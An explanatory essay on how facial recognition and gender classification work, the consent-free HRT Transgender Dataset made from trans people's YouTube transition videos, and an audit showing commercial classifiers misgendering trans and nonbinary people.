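# Facial recognition and image labelling without consent, and their use in policing, with attention to trans and nonbinary people

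## How computers recognise faces and label photographs

In facial recognition, a computer compares images of faces to determine whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through border gates. Police forces use it to identify unknown people, and these searches have sometimes led to the arrest of the wrong person. Some forces also scan crowds live. Related software labels photographs with words such as "woman" or "beard". Both kinds of software depend on very large numbers of photographs, which the collectors mostly gathered without asking the people in them.

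These technologies pose particular risks to trans people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and to nonbinary people, whose gender is not simply man or woman. Software that assigns a gender to a face can assign the wrong one. A search that links a person's current photograph to an old one can reveal a past they had kept private.

Work on facial recognition began in the mid-1960s. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the bodies that advise the US government on science, Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had operators mark points on each photograph by hand. A computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. The decisive change came in 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network (a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting its internal numbers) on 800 to 1,200 photographs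 of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, the industry largely replaced its hand-designed methods with neural networks.

### From a photograph to a score

A detector first finds the face in the picture, then usually straightens it, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. During training, developers give the network many photographs labelled by identity, and the network adjusts until pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Finally, a comparator treats two templates as points in a space of many dimensions and uses the distance or angle between them to produce a similarity score.

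The numbers in a template are biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. The National Academies warn that an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into something resembling the original face. Templates can also reveal other facts about a person, including their sex.

Each developer scores matches on its own scale, and the scores are not percentages, although operators sometimes read them that way. Patrick Grother tests the accuracy of commercial algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His *Face Recognition* (2026) gives the scores that several algorithms produced for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while a 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.562, a failure on NEC's scale. A low score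 does not prove that two people are different, since a badly focused picture also lowers the score.

### Verification and identification

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, a border gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. Identification is a one-to-many search that tries to find out who a person is by comparing their face with many stored ones. The stored faces are called a gallery, and a police gallery of wanted people is called a watchlist.

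A gallery stores other information with the faces. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of explanatory slides, shows example entries with a name and a flight number, a LinkedIn profile, or a note that an unknown person was in London on a certain day in 2005. A successful search therefore returns whatever the gallery's owner has attached to the picture, even if it is out of date or doesn't include a name.

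Operators run these searches in two ways. An automated system reports only faces whose score reaches a threshold, a cut-off chosen by the system's owner. In criminal investigations, operators usually set no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them is the right one.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

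A false match occurs when the system reports two different people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it reports two images of one person as different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. In one of NIST's examples, a search returns eight candidates, and the top two score 3.142 and 2.998. With the threshold at 3.0, the system reports only the first. At 2.9 it also reports the second, who must be a false match if the first is correct. At 3.2 it reports nobody, and so misses the right person if that person is in the database. No threshold eliminates both errors, and only a better algorithm or a better photograph reduces both at once.

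The right threshold depends on who is affected by each kind of mistake. A false non-match at a phone's lock screen means the owner has to try again. Almost everyone who walks past a watchlist system at a stadium is absent from the list, so nearly every search could falsely match a bystander.

When an investigative search has no threshold, the reviewer has to reject the false matches. If the wanted person is not in the gallery, the software still returns its 50 faces, and all of them are wrong. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of non-matching faces has about a 40 per cent chance of accepting at least one of the 50. Reviewers do not reliably achieve even that error rate. In a 2017 test that gave participants three months to judge 20 pairs of portraits, 7 of 57 trained forensic examiners got every pair right, as did 2 of 30 people who do the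 first review in police investigations.

### How gallery size multiplies false matches

Apple claims that its Face ID phone lock produces a false match in roughly one comparison out of a million, and a phone normally has only one enrolled face to compare. If an algorithm with a one-in-a-million error rate searched a gallery of a million faces for someone who was not in it, it would make a million comparisons and return one false match on average.

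The chance of getting at least one takes another step. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f, where f is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N, and therefore:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a system falsely matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of a million faces has about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false match. A search of ten million faces would produce ten false matches on average, and only about one such search in 22,000 would produce none.

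| Faces in the gallery | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Even a small gallery, as in the top row, can produce regular false alarms if it is searched often. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats in its gallery and 10,000 visitors a day. At the same false match rate, staff should expect five false alarms a day, because comparing every visitor with every cheat takes five million comparisons.

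Real systems depart from this arithmetic. Comparisons are not independent, because a blurred face, or a face with many lookalikes, can match several entries. This concentrates false matches in fewer searches without changing the average. Some algorithms do not search by making N separate comparisons, and a few keep false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows. Owners of large galleries also raise the threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, from April 2025, gives NEC's error rate in a search of 12 million police mugshots as 0.07 per cent, the best in the world. NIST's ranking counts missed matches while holding false alarms to three per thousand searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. By the formula above, that limit requires a false match rate of about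 one in four billion per comparison.

The technology can be extremely accurate on mugshots, but accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not facing a good camera, and no threshold separates identical twins. Grother also shows that very small, low-resolution faces can raise the similarity score between two different people, which matters for images cut from security footage.

The false match rate also differs between groups. For one algorithm set to an overall rate of 3 in 100,000, NIST measured about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, using good frontal portraits. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so the older Nigerian women get far more false matches. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin, but false matches vary between groups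 even in excellent pictures. One reason can be that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

These tables group people by age, region of birth and sex (male or female). They have no category for trans or nonbinary people, so they give no error rate for them.

### Recognising, classifying and labelling

Grother separates recognition, which concerns who is in an image, from analysis, which concerns "what about an image". Gender classification is a form of analysis in which software assigns a gender, usually male or female, to a face without comparing it with other faces. Image labelling is broader and attaches words or descriptions to whatever the software detects in a picture, whether a dog, a uniform or a "man". Developers train such systems on pictures paired with words, and the words people chose for those pictures influence the labels the systems produce.

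Journalists and campaigners often confuse facial recognition, which identifies people, with software that classifies faces by traits such as gender. The best-known example concerns *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software classified up to 35 per cent of dark-skinned women as men. The National Academies point out that this software could not identify anyone, but the study is widely taken as evidence about facial recognition. When subjects cooperate, recognition algorithms now fail to match two photographs of the same person less than 1 per cent of the time.

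The distinction between recognition and classification matters for trans people because the two can cause different harms. A recognition system may correctly match a trans woman to her passport while a classifier running on the same picture labels her a man. The classifier has misgendered her, which means it has described her as a gender she is not. A classifier that offers only two genders is always wrong about a nonbinary person, however accurate it is by its maker's measure. Recognition can cause harm even when it is accurate, by identifying someone who did not want to be found.

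### Consent, and uses that come later

Informed consent requires a person to know who will use their photograph, how, and with what risks. They must agree to a specific purpose, not merely fail to object, so agreeing to a passport photograph does not cover using it to train software. The choice must be free, which is doubtful when refusing means losing a job or a service, and the person must be able to withdraw consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines consent in much the same way. Police forces usually rely on legal powers instead of consent, and disputes are then about how far those powers extend.

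Posting a picture online meets almost none of these requirements. Often the person in the picture did not post it. Grother lists weddings, conferences and company websites among the places where anyone can easily obtain a face. Researchers who needed millions of labelled faces gathered photographs from the web to avoid the cost of commissioning them. Labeled Faces in the Wild and MS-Celeb-1M both began that way. Several such databases have since disappeared because of privacy and ethical concerns.

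Photographs are often kept after they have served their original purpose, and what software can do with them changes over time. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, show that one company's algorithms missed 31 per cent of the matches in a gallery of 1.6 million in 2018 and under 0.3 per cent in 2023, with false alarms held at 1 per cent. Someone who agreed to a picture before that improvement could not have weighed a search that did not yet work. Even if the photographs are never shared, an agency that runs a newer algorithm over its old files can find pairs of pictures of the same person that nobody had connected before.

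Consent is especially hard to withdraw in practice. Deleting a picture from a website does not remove existing copies or undo the training of a network that has already learned from it. NIST notes that even within a single gallery, some of the data structures that make searching fast also make it hard to delete one person's data.

### What old photographs, names and sex markers reveal

Many trans people change their name, their appearance or the sex marker (M or F) on their documents, though some change all of these and others none. Older records usually remain. A stranger can learn that someone is trans from a former name in a caption, a school portrait beside a recent one, or an F on one file and an M on another. The decision to disclose this belongs to the trans person, who could lose work, housing or safety as a result.

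Official data already contain such mismatches. NIST's test gallery of border-crossing photographs covers nearly 350,000 people, 0.2 per cent of whom have photographs with differing sex markers. NIST says this could be because the person reported a different sex or because someone made a typing error. An official looking at the file could not tell which had happened, and might guess.

Facial recognition can link photographs of the same person without a shared name. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with pictures of himself from other years, the latest from 2021 and one in full profile. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first. This is evidence about how they handle ageing and pose in one man's photographs, but it doesn't show how well they recognise a face after gender transition. Changes in hairstyle and cosmetics can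 lower a match score, and a failed match can cause problems for a trans traveller who has to prove at a border that their passport is theirs. A successful search can bring up an old photograph with the person's old name and sex marker.

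## The HRT Transgender Dataset and its use of transition videos without consent

Around 2011, a student showed Karl Ricanek, a professor of computer science at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, a YouTube video of a person whose face changed during hormone replacement therapy (HRT), the oestrogen or testosterone treatment that many trans people take. Ricanek's group looked for ways to break the facial recognition systems it worked on. He recalls in The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017) that he thought no system of the time could recognise the person afterwards. His team found similar videos, took frames from them and built the HRT Transgender Dataset, which covers 38 people. In 2013 the team began offering it to other researchers.

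### Why people made the videos

To make a transition video, a person films or photographs themselves at intervals over a year or more after starting hormones, then edits the results together, often with commentary on what changed and when. *Autobiography of an Audit* (Keyes, Austin and Zimmer, 2020) describes how trans people often struggled to get reliable information about obtaining hormones or surgery, and how video communities came to provide it, along with social support. Danielle, one of the 38, told The Verge that other people's montages had helped her and that she wanted to "pay it forward".

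### The border-security argument

Ricanek presented his research as a security problem, asking whether a terrorist could take hormones to change their face and cross a border that relied on facial recognition. In Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, he imagines a few dollars' worth of black-market oestrogen defeating a billion-dollar system. The scenario depends on a false non-match, where the system fails to match two images of the same person. This helps someone on a watchlist, because the system lets them through unrecognised. It doesn't help an ordinary traveller whose face fails to match their passport, because an officer will then check them by hand.

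Some evidence supported the technical half of this worry. The International Society for Sexual Medicine's *Hormonal Therapy Changes Facial Features in Transgender Patients, Study Finds* describes Dutch research that found facial changes within the first year of treatment. Alonso-Fernandez and Bigun (2023) note in *Periocular Biometrics*, a review of identifying people by the area around their eyes, that face matchers in the Wilmington experiments began to fail after only a few months of hormones.

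There was no evidence for the other half, that anyone would do this, and there is no known case of a person taking hormones to get past a face scanner. Anyone who tried would need months of treatment, would have to live with its effects on the rest of their body, and would still face every other check at the border. In VentureBeat's *How a flawed biometrics research project singled out LGBTQ+ individuals* (2022), Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher who later investigated the dataset, compares the idea to cutting off one's legs to evade a height detector. Keyes also objects that the scenario repeats an old stereotype of trans people as deceivers.

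### What the matching experiments measured

*Is the eye region more reliable than the face?* (Mahalingam and Ricanek, 2013) compared matching pictures of the same person by the whole face with matching them by the periocular region (the eye, lids, lashes and brow). It used hand-designed measurements of texture. One, the local binary pattern, records which of each pixel's neighbours are lighter and which are darker, then counts how often each arrangement occurs. Another counts the directions of edges. Matching by the eye region worked better. According to *Robust Transgender Face Recognition* (Kumar, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016), this first study used only 11 people and found an average gain of just over 4 per cent.

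*Investigating the Periocular-Based Face Recognition Across Gender Transformation* (Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert, 2014) extended the test to all 38 people, whose videos covered periods of several months to three years. Alonso-Fernandez and Bigun report the scores as equal error rates. This is the share of wrong decisions at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, so tossing a coin would score 50 per cent.

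| What the software compared | Right person ranked first | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eye region | 57.79% | 35.21% |
| Whole face | 46.69% | 38.6% |
| Nose | 44.57% | 41.82% |
| Mouth | 39.24% | 43.25% |
| Commercial system, higher score | 36.99% | not reported |
| Commercial system, lower score | 29.37% | not reported |

These are poor results, even for the best matcher. At its equal error rate, the eye-region matcher would accept about one in three pairs of strangers as the same person. It ranked the right person first more than half the time, but it had at most 38 people to choose from, and a police gallery may hold millions. The 2014 abstract gives the eye region's lead over one of the commercial products as 56.23 per cent, which sounds larger than it is because it is a relative figure (57.79 divided by 36.99). The gap between the two scores is about 21 percentage points.

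Kumar and colleagues tried to model the effect of hormones directly. They assumed that therapy changes different faces in similar ways at similar times, so that software could learn the typical change and set it aside. Their model describes a face as a sum:

x = μ + Aα + Bβ + η

Here x is the list of measurements from one picture and μ is the average over all pictures. Aα is what stays constant in a person's appearance, Bβ is the change associated with a given number of months on hormones, and η is random noise. The software estimates A and B from training pictures labelled with both an identity and a date. To match a new picture, it compares only the constant part with the constant parts of the other pictures.

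The method needed dated pictures, and only 13 of the 38 people had labelled their videos with the time since they began treatment. The researchers took 29,475 images from those 13 people's videos, trained the model on 900 and tested it on the other 28,575, repeating the random split ten times. The model identified the right person 82.36 per cent of the time. The best standard method they tried, which picks the most similar training picture, was right 76.35 per cent of the time.

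However, the same 13 people appear in both the training and the test pictures, and the training pictures come from many stages of their treatment. The software therefore had recent examples of each face to work from. A border system usually has only one old photograph of a person, so the 82 per cent figure is little evidence of how well such a system would work.

No public test since then appears to have repeated this one with current software and real photographs from before and after transition. NIST's demographic tables can't substitute for such a test because they classify people only as male or female. The closest evidence comes from *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (2020), which tested six neural networks on portraits that software had altered to look like the other sex. Five matched between 88.6 and 100 per cent of the altered faces to the originals,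 and the sixth matched fewer than half. The network that did best on ordinary face matching also matched the most altered faces.

That paper counts these matches as "errors", in inverted commas, because a human observer would reject them at once. It also concedes that a trans person is the same person before and after transition, in which case a match is correct. Still, a digital edit is a weak substitute for years of hormones and ageing, and nobody in the test was known to be trans. *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery* uses real photographs of trans women, but it measured which gender the software assigned before and after surgery, not whether the software could tell that the two pictures showed the same woman.

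Ricanek's view had not changed much by 2022. That September, he told a US government forum that hormone therapy can alter skin density and blood vessels enough to fool the software, according to Biometric Update's *Prominent facial recognition researcher scraped videos of trans people, left dataset exposed*. But if the 2020 result holds for real faces, the problem he set out to solve has largely gone away, and modern software may already be able to link a trans person's current face to a picture from before transition.

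### Ten thousand images or a million

Published accounts disagree about the size of the dataset. Kayser-Bril, in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, gives about 10,000 pictures. Mahalingam, Ricanek and Albert count more than 1.2 million. The smaller figure probably comes from the dataset's web page, where Ricanek advertised an average of 278 images per subject, which amounts to 10,564 images for 38 subjects.

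The larger figure counts video frames. All the accounts give the number of people as 38, so it works out at about 31,600 frames per person, or roughly 18 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. Many of those frames must be nearly identical. Anyone who held the videos could choose how many frames to extract, which explains how Kumar and colleagues got almost 30,000 pictures from 13 people. Both figures can be right if they describe different selections from the same videos.

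### The public account and the emails

The dataset attracted little notice outside the field until 2017, when Adam Harvey, an artist who studies such datasets, found it and posted about it on Twitter. Ricanek told The Verge that the dataset consisted of links to YouTube videos, not the videos themselves, that he had never shared it for commercial purposes, and that he had stopped giving out access three years earlier. He said his team had tried to contact the people in the videos "as a courtesy", but might have included those who did not answer. The team also told journalists and subjects that the videos carried Creative Commons licences, which permit others to reuse a work.

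Keyes and Jeanie Austin, a librarian in San Francisco, set out to check this. Both are trans, and neither appears in the dataset. They used North Carolina's public records law to obtain about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017. In *Feeling fixes*, published in 2022, they report that the documents contradicted almost every part of the team's story.

All the videos they could identify carried YouTube's standard licence rather than a Creative Commons licence. At the time of the collection, the standard licence prohibited reuse outside YouTube.

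Keyes and Austin found no record that the team had contacted any subject. This proves little by itself, because the team collected the videos in 2011 and 2012 and the university lost most of its emails from before 2014 when it changed computer systems. But in September 2015 Gayathri Mahalingam, Ricanek's co-author, told an outside researcher that he could not publish the images because the team had compiled them without the subjects' written agreement. Danielle says nobody contacted her. Another person said the same when they wrote to Ricanek in 2017 after finding their own face in one of his papers. Chase Ross, another of the 38, learned of the dataset from Vice and was "literally shocked". Ricanek maintains that he wrote to everyone whose details he could find, and that nobody refused. He may well have written to some of them, but he has since acknowledged to VentureBeat that not everyone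 consented.

The team had also shared much more than links. In February 2015 Mahalingam pointed out to Ricanek that 13 of the videos had gone offline, so the team could not share images from them without the users' permission. She asked whether she could send a requester the cropped images anyway. He agreed, but said he did not want to make a habit of it. Ricanek has said publicly that he ended distribution in 2014, but Keyes and Austin found that the team was granting access as late as 2017.

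The full video files were in a Dropbox folder that was still accessible in April 2021. Keyes and Austin write that the link needed no password, but Vice reports that the university released both the link and a password to them among the emails. Ricanek accused the pair of hacking the folder, which Keyes denied. He told VentureBeat that a colleague had set it up without his knowledge, that a stranger would have struggled to find its address, and that he took it down as soon as he heard about it. The emails about the folder were also sent to him. An unlisted address keeps out casual visitors, but not people who are forwarded the link.

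### Where the copies went

Fifteen institutions in seven countries made 16 requests for the dataset, and the team approved them all. The requests came from psychology, marketing and business studies as well as computer vision, and at least one was for work as minor as an undergraduate project. One requester planned to have the pictures labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

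The dataset also reached people who had not requested it. A doctoral student who had received it became a professor elsewhere and gave it to his own students. A group in Norway used it although none of its members had asked for it; they had earlier worked with a researcher in India who had requested it. One recipient, who was trans, decided not to use the data. None of the recipients who answered Keyes and Austin had heard from Ricanek that they should delete their copies.

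Ricanek regards this as limited use, and 16 requests is a small number by the standards of the field. He also told VentureBeat that the data was only used to test existing algorithms, since nobody could build a recognition system from 38 people. This fairly describes the team's own published experiments and what 38 faces can do, but not what recipients did, because Kumar and colleagues trained a model on part of the dataset, if only a small one. There is no sign that a police force or border agency received it. Ricanek says none did, and that neither the FBI nor the US Army, which funded other work of his, paid for this.

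Pictures from the dataset also remained in published papers after the dataset itself was gone. Computer vision papers usually include sample images, so several show subjects before and after hormones, side by side. The person who complained in 2017 asked Ricanek to remove theirs, and he replied that this might not be possible with a paper from 2013. Vice found it still online in 2022. In later presentations he put a small yellow box over each subject's eyes. The box hides the most useful region for matching, but in his team's own experiment, matching on the nose alone ranked the right person first 44.57 per cent of the time.

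For some of the people in the videos, the main harm was the exposure of their earlier appearance. Ricanek recalls one woman telling him by phone that this was her "biggest nightmare", and says he had not thought about it when he began. Danielle, who does not hide that she is trans, worried about others who do, such as soldiers, and about material that teaches people to "spot the trans person".

### The missing ethics review

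At American universities, an ethics committee called an institutional review board examines research on human subjects before it begins. Wilmington's board never examined this project. Ricanek says the board told him he did not need its approval, and the board confirmed to Keyes that it had not required an application, because the images came from a public website. The university also told Vice that federal regulations do not treat publicly available data as private information.

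Keyes and Austin point to the university's guidance, which requires an application if anyone could identify an individual subject from the data. They consulted that guidance in 2021, so it may not reflect the rules of 2011. Their better evidence is that they identified people themselves. Starting from links almost ten years old, they used YouTube and a web archive to reconstruct 29 videos and their uploaders' profiles, including videos the uploaders had since deleted or made private. In 17 cases they also found a name, an email address or another social media account.

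They had not collected the data and had no formal duty to its subjects, and they were uncomfortable with how much they had been able to find. But they decided that they owed the subjects the information because they could provide it, and they emailed seven of the subjects to explain what had happened. None replied. The lack of replies does not show whether the seven were angry, indifferent or no longer reading that account. The same caution applies to Ricanek's remark that no one he contacted had said no.

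### Whether public videos are free to use

The researchers have a stronger defence than some critics allow. The 38 people put their faces on a website that anyone could visit. Viewers needed no permission to watch the videos, remember a face or recognise it later in the street, and software arguably does the same thing faster. Academics also had few alternatives. Adam Harvey Studio's *Origins and Endpoints* describes how Google and Facebook built internal collections of hundreds of millions of face images, which outside researchers could not use, and how those researchers turned to the web instead. The dataset's 38 people are very few compared with the roughly 627,000 in MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset of 4.7 million images taken from the photo site Flickr. Companies such as Clearview AI have since scraped far more images for police searches.

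Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, rejects this defence's assumption that information is either private or public and that anyone may use public information. In *Privacy in Context* (2010) she argues that each social setting has its own norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Privacy is intact as long as the flow of information follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it, a condition she calls contextual integrity.

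Her test compares a new use of information with the old one on five points: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. A departure from the established norms counts against the new use, but the new use may still be justified if it serves important values, or the purposes of the setting, better than the old one did.

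In the Wilmington case, people had posted videos of themselves for viewers who wanted to learn about transition. A laboratory copied the videos and shared them with biometrics researchers, turning personal stories into a set of face images, sorted by identity, of people known to be on hormones. Uploaders could take their videos down from YouTube, and 13 of the videos did go offline, but the laboratory kept its copies and went on sharing them.

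Danielle told The Verge that she "by no means" hid her identity, yet felt that the dataset violated her privacy. Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on the setting also makes sense of this complaint, whereas the simpler view that privacy means secrecy implies that she had none to lose.

YouTube's standard licence at the time already ruled out taking the videos elsewhere. This is evidence against the objection that nobody had agreed on YouTube's norms in 2011 and that critics are reading them back into the past, though the objection has some merit, as only a few of the 38 have spoken publicly. Even a Creative Commons licence would have settled less than the team assumed, because it covers copyright, and permission to copy a film is different from permission to use the face in it for biometric research.

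Another worry is that the theory would condemn any unfamiliar use of public material, including journalism and history. Keyes and Austin traced the people in old videos, which no uploader had expected either. The second part of Nissenbaum's test matters here because Keyes and Austin used what they found to tell those people what others had done with their pictures, which gave them back some control.

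The dataset passes that second part less easily. The security benefit was speculative. Ricanek's better argument is that facial recognition is already used everywhere and that researchers must work with its makers so it does not fail minorities. He is Black, and he compares the case to racial bias in the same systems. Trans people have an interest in passport gates that recognise them, but the same accuracy can expose their old photographs. They might disagree about whether the improvement is worth the risk, and Keyes asks how many trans scholars had any part in the research.

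The Wilmington team could have asked its 38 subjects for consent, left out everyone who did not say yes, and published a smaller dataset. Some later dataset makers have worked only with people who agreed. The MegaFace team, by contrast, could argue that it had no practical way to ask 627,000 people. Ricanek told VentureBeat that he probably would not do the work again. Keyes told Kayser-Bril in 2022 that many computer scientists still considered anything public to be fair game.

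## Commercial gender classifiers tested on self-described photographs

The Wilmington experiments were about recognising a person, not classifying their gender. By 2019 several large companies sold gender classification as part of online face-analysis services. A programmer sent in a photograph, and the company's computers returned the position of any face in it, an estimated age and usually the word "male" or "female". The programmer could then use that word in an app, an advertising screen or a door-entry system without training any software.

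That year, *How Computers See Gender*, by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, tested such services on photographs of people who had stated their own gender. Makers of face datasets usually have strangers guess each person's gender from the picture, so high accuracy on those datasets means that the software's output matches the strangers' guesses.

### What the services offered

The researchers first examined ten services. Eight classified gender, and all eight used only two labels. Seven used male and female, while Clarifai, a small American company, called its feature "gender appearance" and used masculine and feminine. The other two services, from Google and the Bulgarian company Imagga, had no gender classifier.

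Five of the eight classifiers returned a score for how certain the result was. Microsoft, the German company Baseapp and the Chinese service Face++ returned only the word, so a programmer could not tell a confident answer from a near guess. Even the scores could mislead. If there are only two answers, their probabilities add up to one:

p(female) + p(male) = 1

The larger of the two scores can therefore never fall below 0.5, however little evidence the software has. For a photograph of a young woman beside a statue, Clarifai's classifier gave 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that used only the higher-scoring label would have recorded her as female, as it would for a score of 0.99.

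The services also disagreed with one another. IBM's classified a man in drag as female, while Microsoft's classified the same photograph as male.

### Accuracy by hashtag

The researchers asked seven queer, trans or nonbinary acquaintances to suggest words people use for their own gender, then chose seven hashtags that were common on Instagram and had a fairly clear meaning. They collected 350 public photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all, from Instagram's feed of recent posts, because its feed of top posts favours celebrities. Every photograph had to be clear and unfiltered and show one face, with at least three-quarters of it visible, so the conditions were easier than a shop camera would provide.

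The researchers ran the photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, four of which classified gender. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

| Service | #transman | #transwoman | #man | #woman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61.7% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0% |
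| Clarifai | 76.0% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 0% |
| IBM | 71.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 72.8% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 0% |
| Average | 70.5% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

All four services did worse on trans people than on the general hashtags, and worst on trans men, whom they classified as female about three times in ten. The zeros in the last column are there because the services could only answer male or female. Across all seven hashtags, the services were right about half the time, though that figure depends on the researchers' decision to use the same number of pictures for each hashtag.

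Amazon's software got trans men wrong 38 per cent of the time, with 134 errors in 350 photographs. This is the number most often quoted from the study, but it is quoted as the error rate for software in general. The average error for trans men across the four services was 29.5 per cent, and the lowest was Clarifai's 24 per cent. (The study's text names Microsoft as the most accurate on trans men, but its counts show that Clarifai was.) With 350 photographs, chance could move Amazon's figure by about five percentage points either way, too little to explain its gap from the other three.

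The results are uncertain partly because of chance, but also because people choose which photographs to tag. A trans man whom strangers always take for a man may not tag his pictures #transman, while someone documenting his first months on testosterone may do so every week. The error rate for trans men in general could therefore be lower than the table suggests. The hashtags also overlap. Some of the people under #man are probably trans, and some of those under #transman may be nonbinary, in which case "male" was not really a correct answer. The researchers did not analyse skin tone, although *Gender Shades* had shown the year before that it mattered.

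Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their classifiers on few or no trans people, and on a narrower range of men than of women. This would fit the results, but the study could not check it because the companies did not disclose their training data. The companies would hardly have noticed the problem in an ordinary accuracy test. If trans men and trans women each made up 0.5 per cent of a test set, the average service would score 97.8 per cent overall, compared with just under 98 per cent on a set with no trans people.

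### Contradictory labels on one picture

The same companies also sold image labelling. Google had no gender classifier, but its labels included words such as "lady". The researchers read the labels that all five services gave to 100 photographs from each hashtag.

The services often gave contradictory labels to a photograph of one person. Microsoft's service labelled a woman in a low-cut red dress "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". It classified a muscular trans man with glasses correctly but also labelled him both "man" and "woman". Clarifai labelled the photograph of the woman beside the statue "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904, as well as "child" and "adult".

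This happens because labelling software estimates the probability of each label separately, so the probabilities for "boy" and "girl" don't have to add up to one. The labels also don't have to match the gender classifier's result. Amazon's classifier gave one picture a score of 0.992 for female, while the label "female" scored 0.612 on the same picture.

Make-up and hair seemed to explain some labels. Microsoft's software labelled a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "woman", and Google's labelled him "lady". But Microsoft's also labelled a thin blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick "boy". The researchers could not work out which details had produced which labels.

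The labels reflected an assumption that men are the default. Women received labels such as "actress" and "starlet", and IBM's list included "women's shorts", whereas the only comparable labels for men were "muscle man" and "male person". No service had a label for a trans man or a trans woman. The software also missed information that a human viewer would have used. An agender person (someone with no gender) wore a T-shirt reading "not cis" (cis means not trans), but three classifiers returned "male" and Amazon's returned "female". Microsoft's returned "female" for a bearded trans man holding up a syringe, apparently of testosterone.

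Some captions suggest how such results might affect the people photographed. One trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready, only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Three of the four classifiers also misgendered her. Another trans woman, who was having a hard day with dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or how others see it), received the labels "lady" and "girl", which she might have welcomed. Neither woman saw her results, so these effects are the researchers' conjecture.

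### The study's own use of photographs

The researchers did not ask the people in the 2,450 photographs for permission. Like the Wilmington team, they gathered pictures that trans people had posted for other purposes and ran them through face software.

The researchers took precautions that the Wilmington team had not. They stored no usernames, deleted the pictures and posts afterwards, and never published or shared the dataset. The pictures printed in the paper are stock photographs of other people, and the researchers reworded captions so that nobody could search for the text and find who had posted it. They read each company's terms before uploading anything. They excluded Face++, which reserved the right to use customers' photographs for its own research, and used only services that either kept no images or let customers opt out.

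These measures greatly reduced the risk of exposure, but they are not consent. The researchers argue that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk, because no suitable photographs of trans people with self-stated genders existed. This argument has some merit, since the companies had not published such a test themselves. But the researchers also advise dataset makers to obtain explicit consent and keep renewing it, and they don't explain why they could not have written to at least some of the account holders. Doing so would have produced a smaller sample, perhaps one tilted towards people comfortable with the research.

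### Whether a face can show a gender

Keyes (2018) had already argued in *The Misgendering Machines* that better training data would not be enough to fix these errors. Keyes reviewed 58 papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Fifty-five treated gender as having two categories, 42 as something that cannot change, and 35 as a matter of physical features.

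Most of the remaining papers left these assumptions undiscussed rather than rejecting them. Keyes had to infer some authors' views from small hints. One paper said a picture tagged as female probably showed "a man in a wig", and Keyes counted this as treating gender as unchangeable because the authors had not considered that the person might be trans. Another reader might classify a few such papers differently. The finding about two categories is firmer, since it usually rests on a plain statement or on the labels in a dataset.

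Later work suggests that the field has been slow to change. *From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024) reviewed 50 papers and found that only seven considered trans and nonbinary people.

The first part of Keyes's argument is that errors, which every classifier makes, amount to discrimination when they fall mostly on one group that already faces the same mistake in shops, clinics and offices. Better training data could in principle address this part.

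The second part would apply even to a classifier with no measurable errors. Trans people know their gender by knowing themselves, and it is not the one other people assigned to them. A classifier assigns a gender without asking. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version of such a system "a contradiction in terms", however many trans people appear in its training data. Adding categories does not help, because the software still assigns each person to one.

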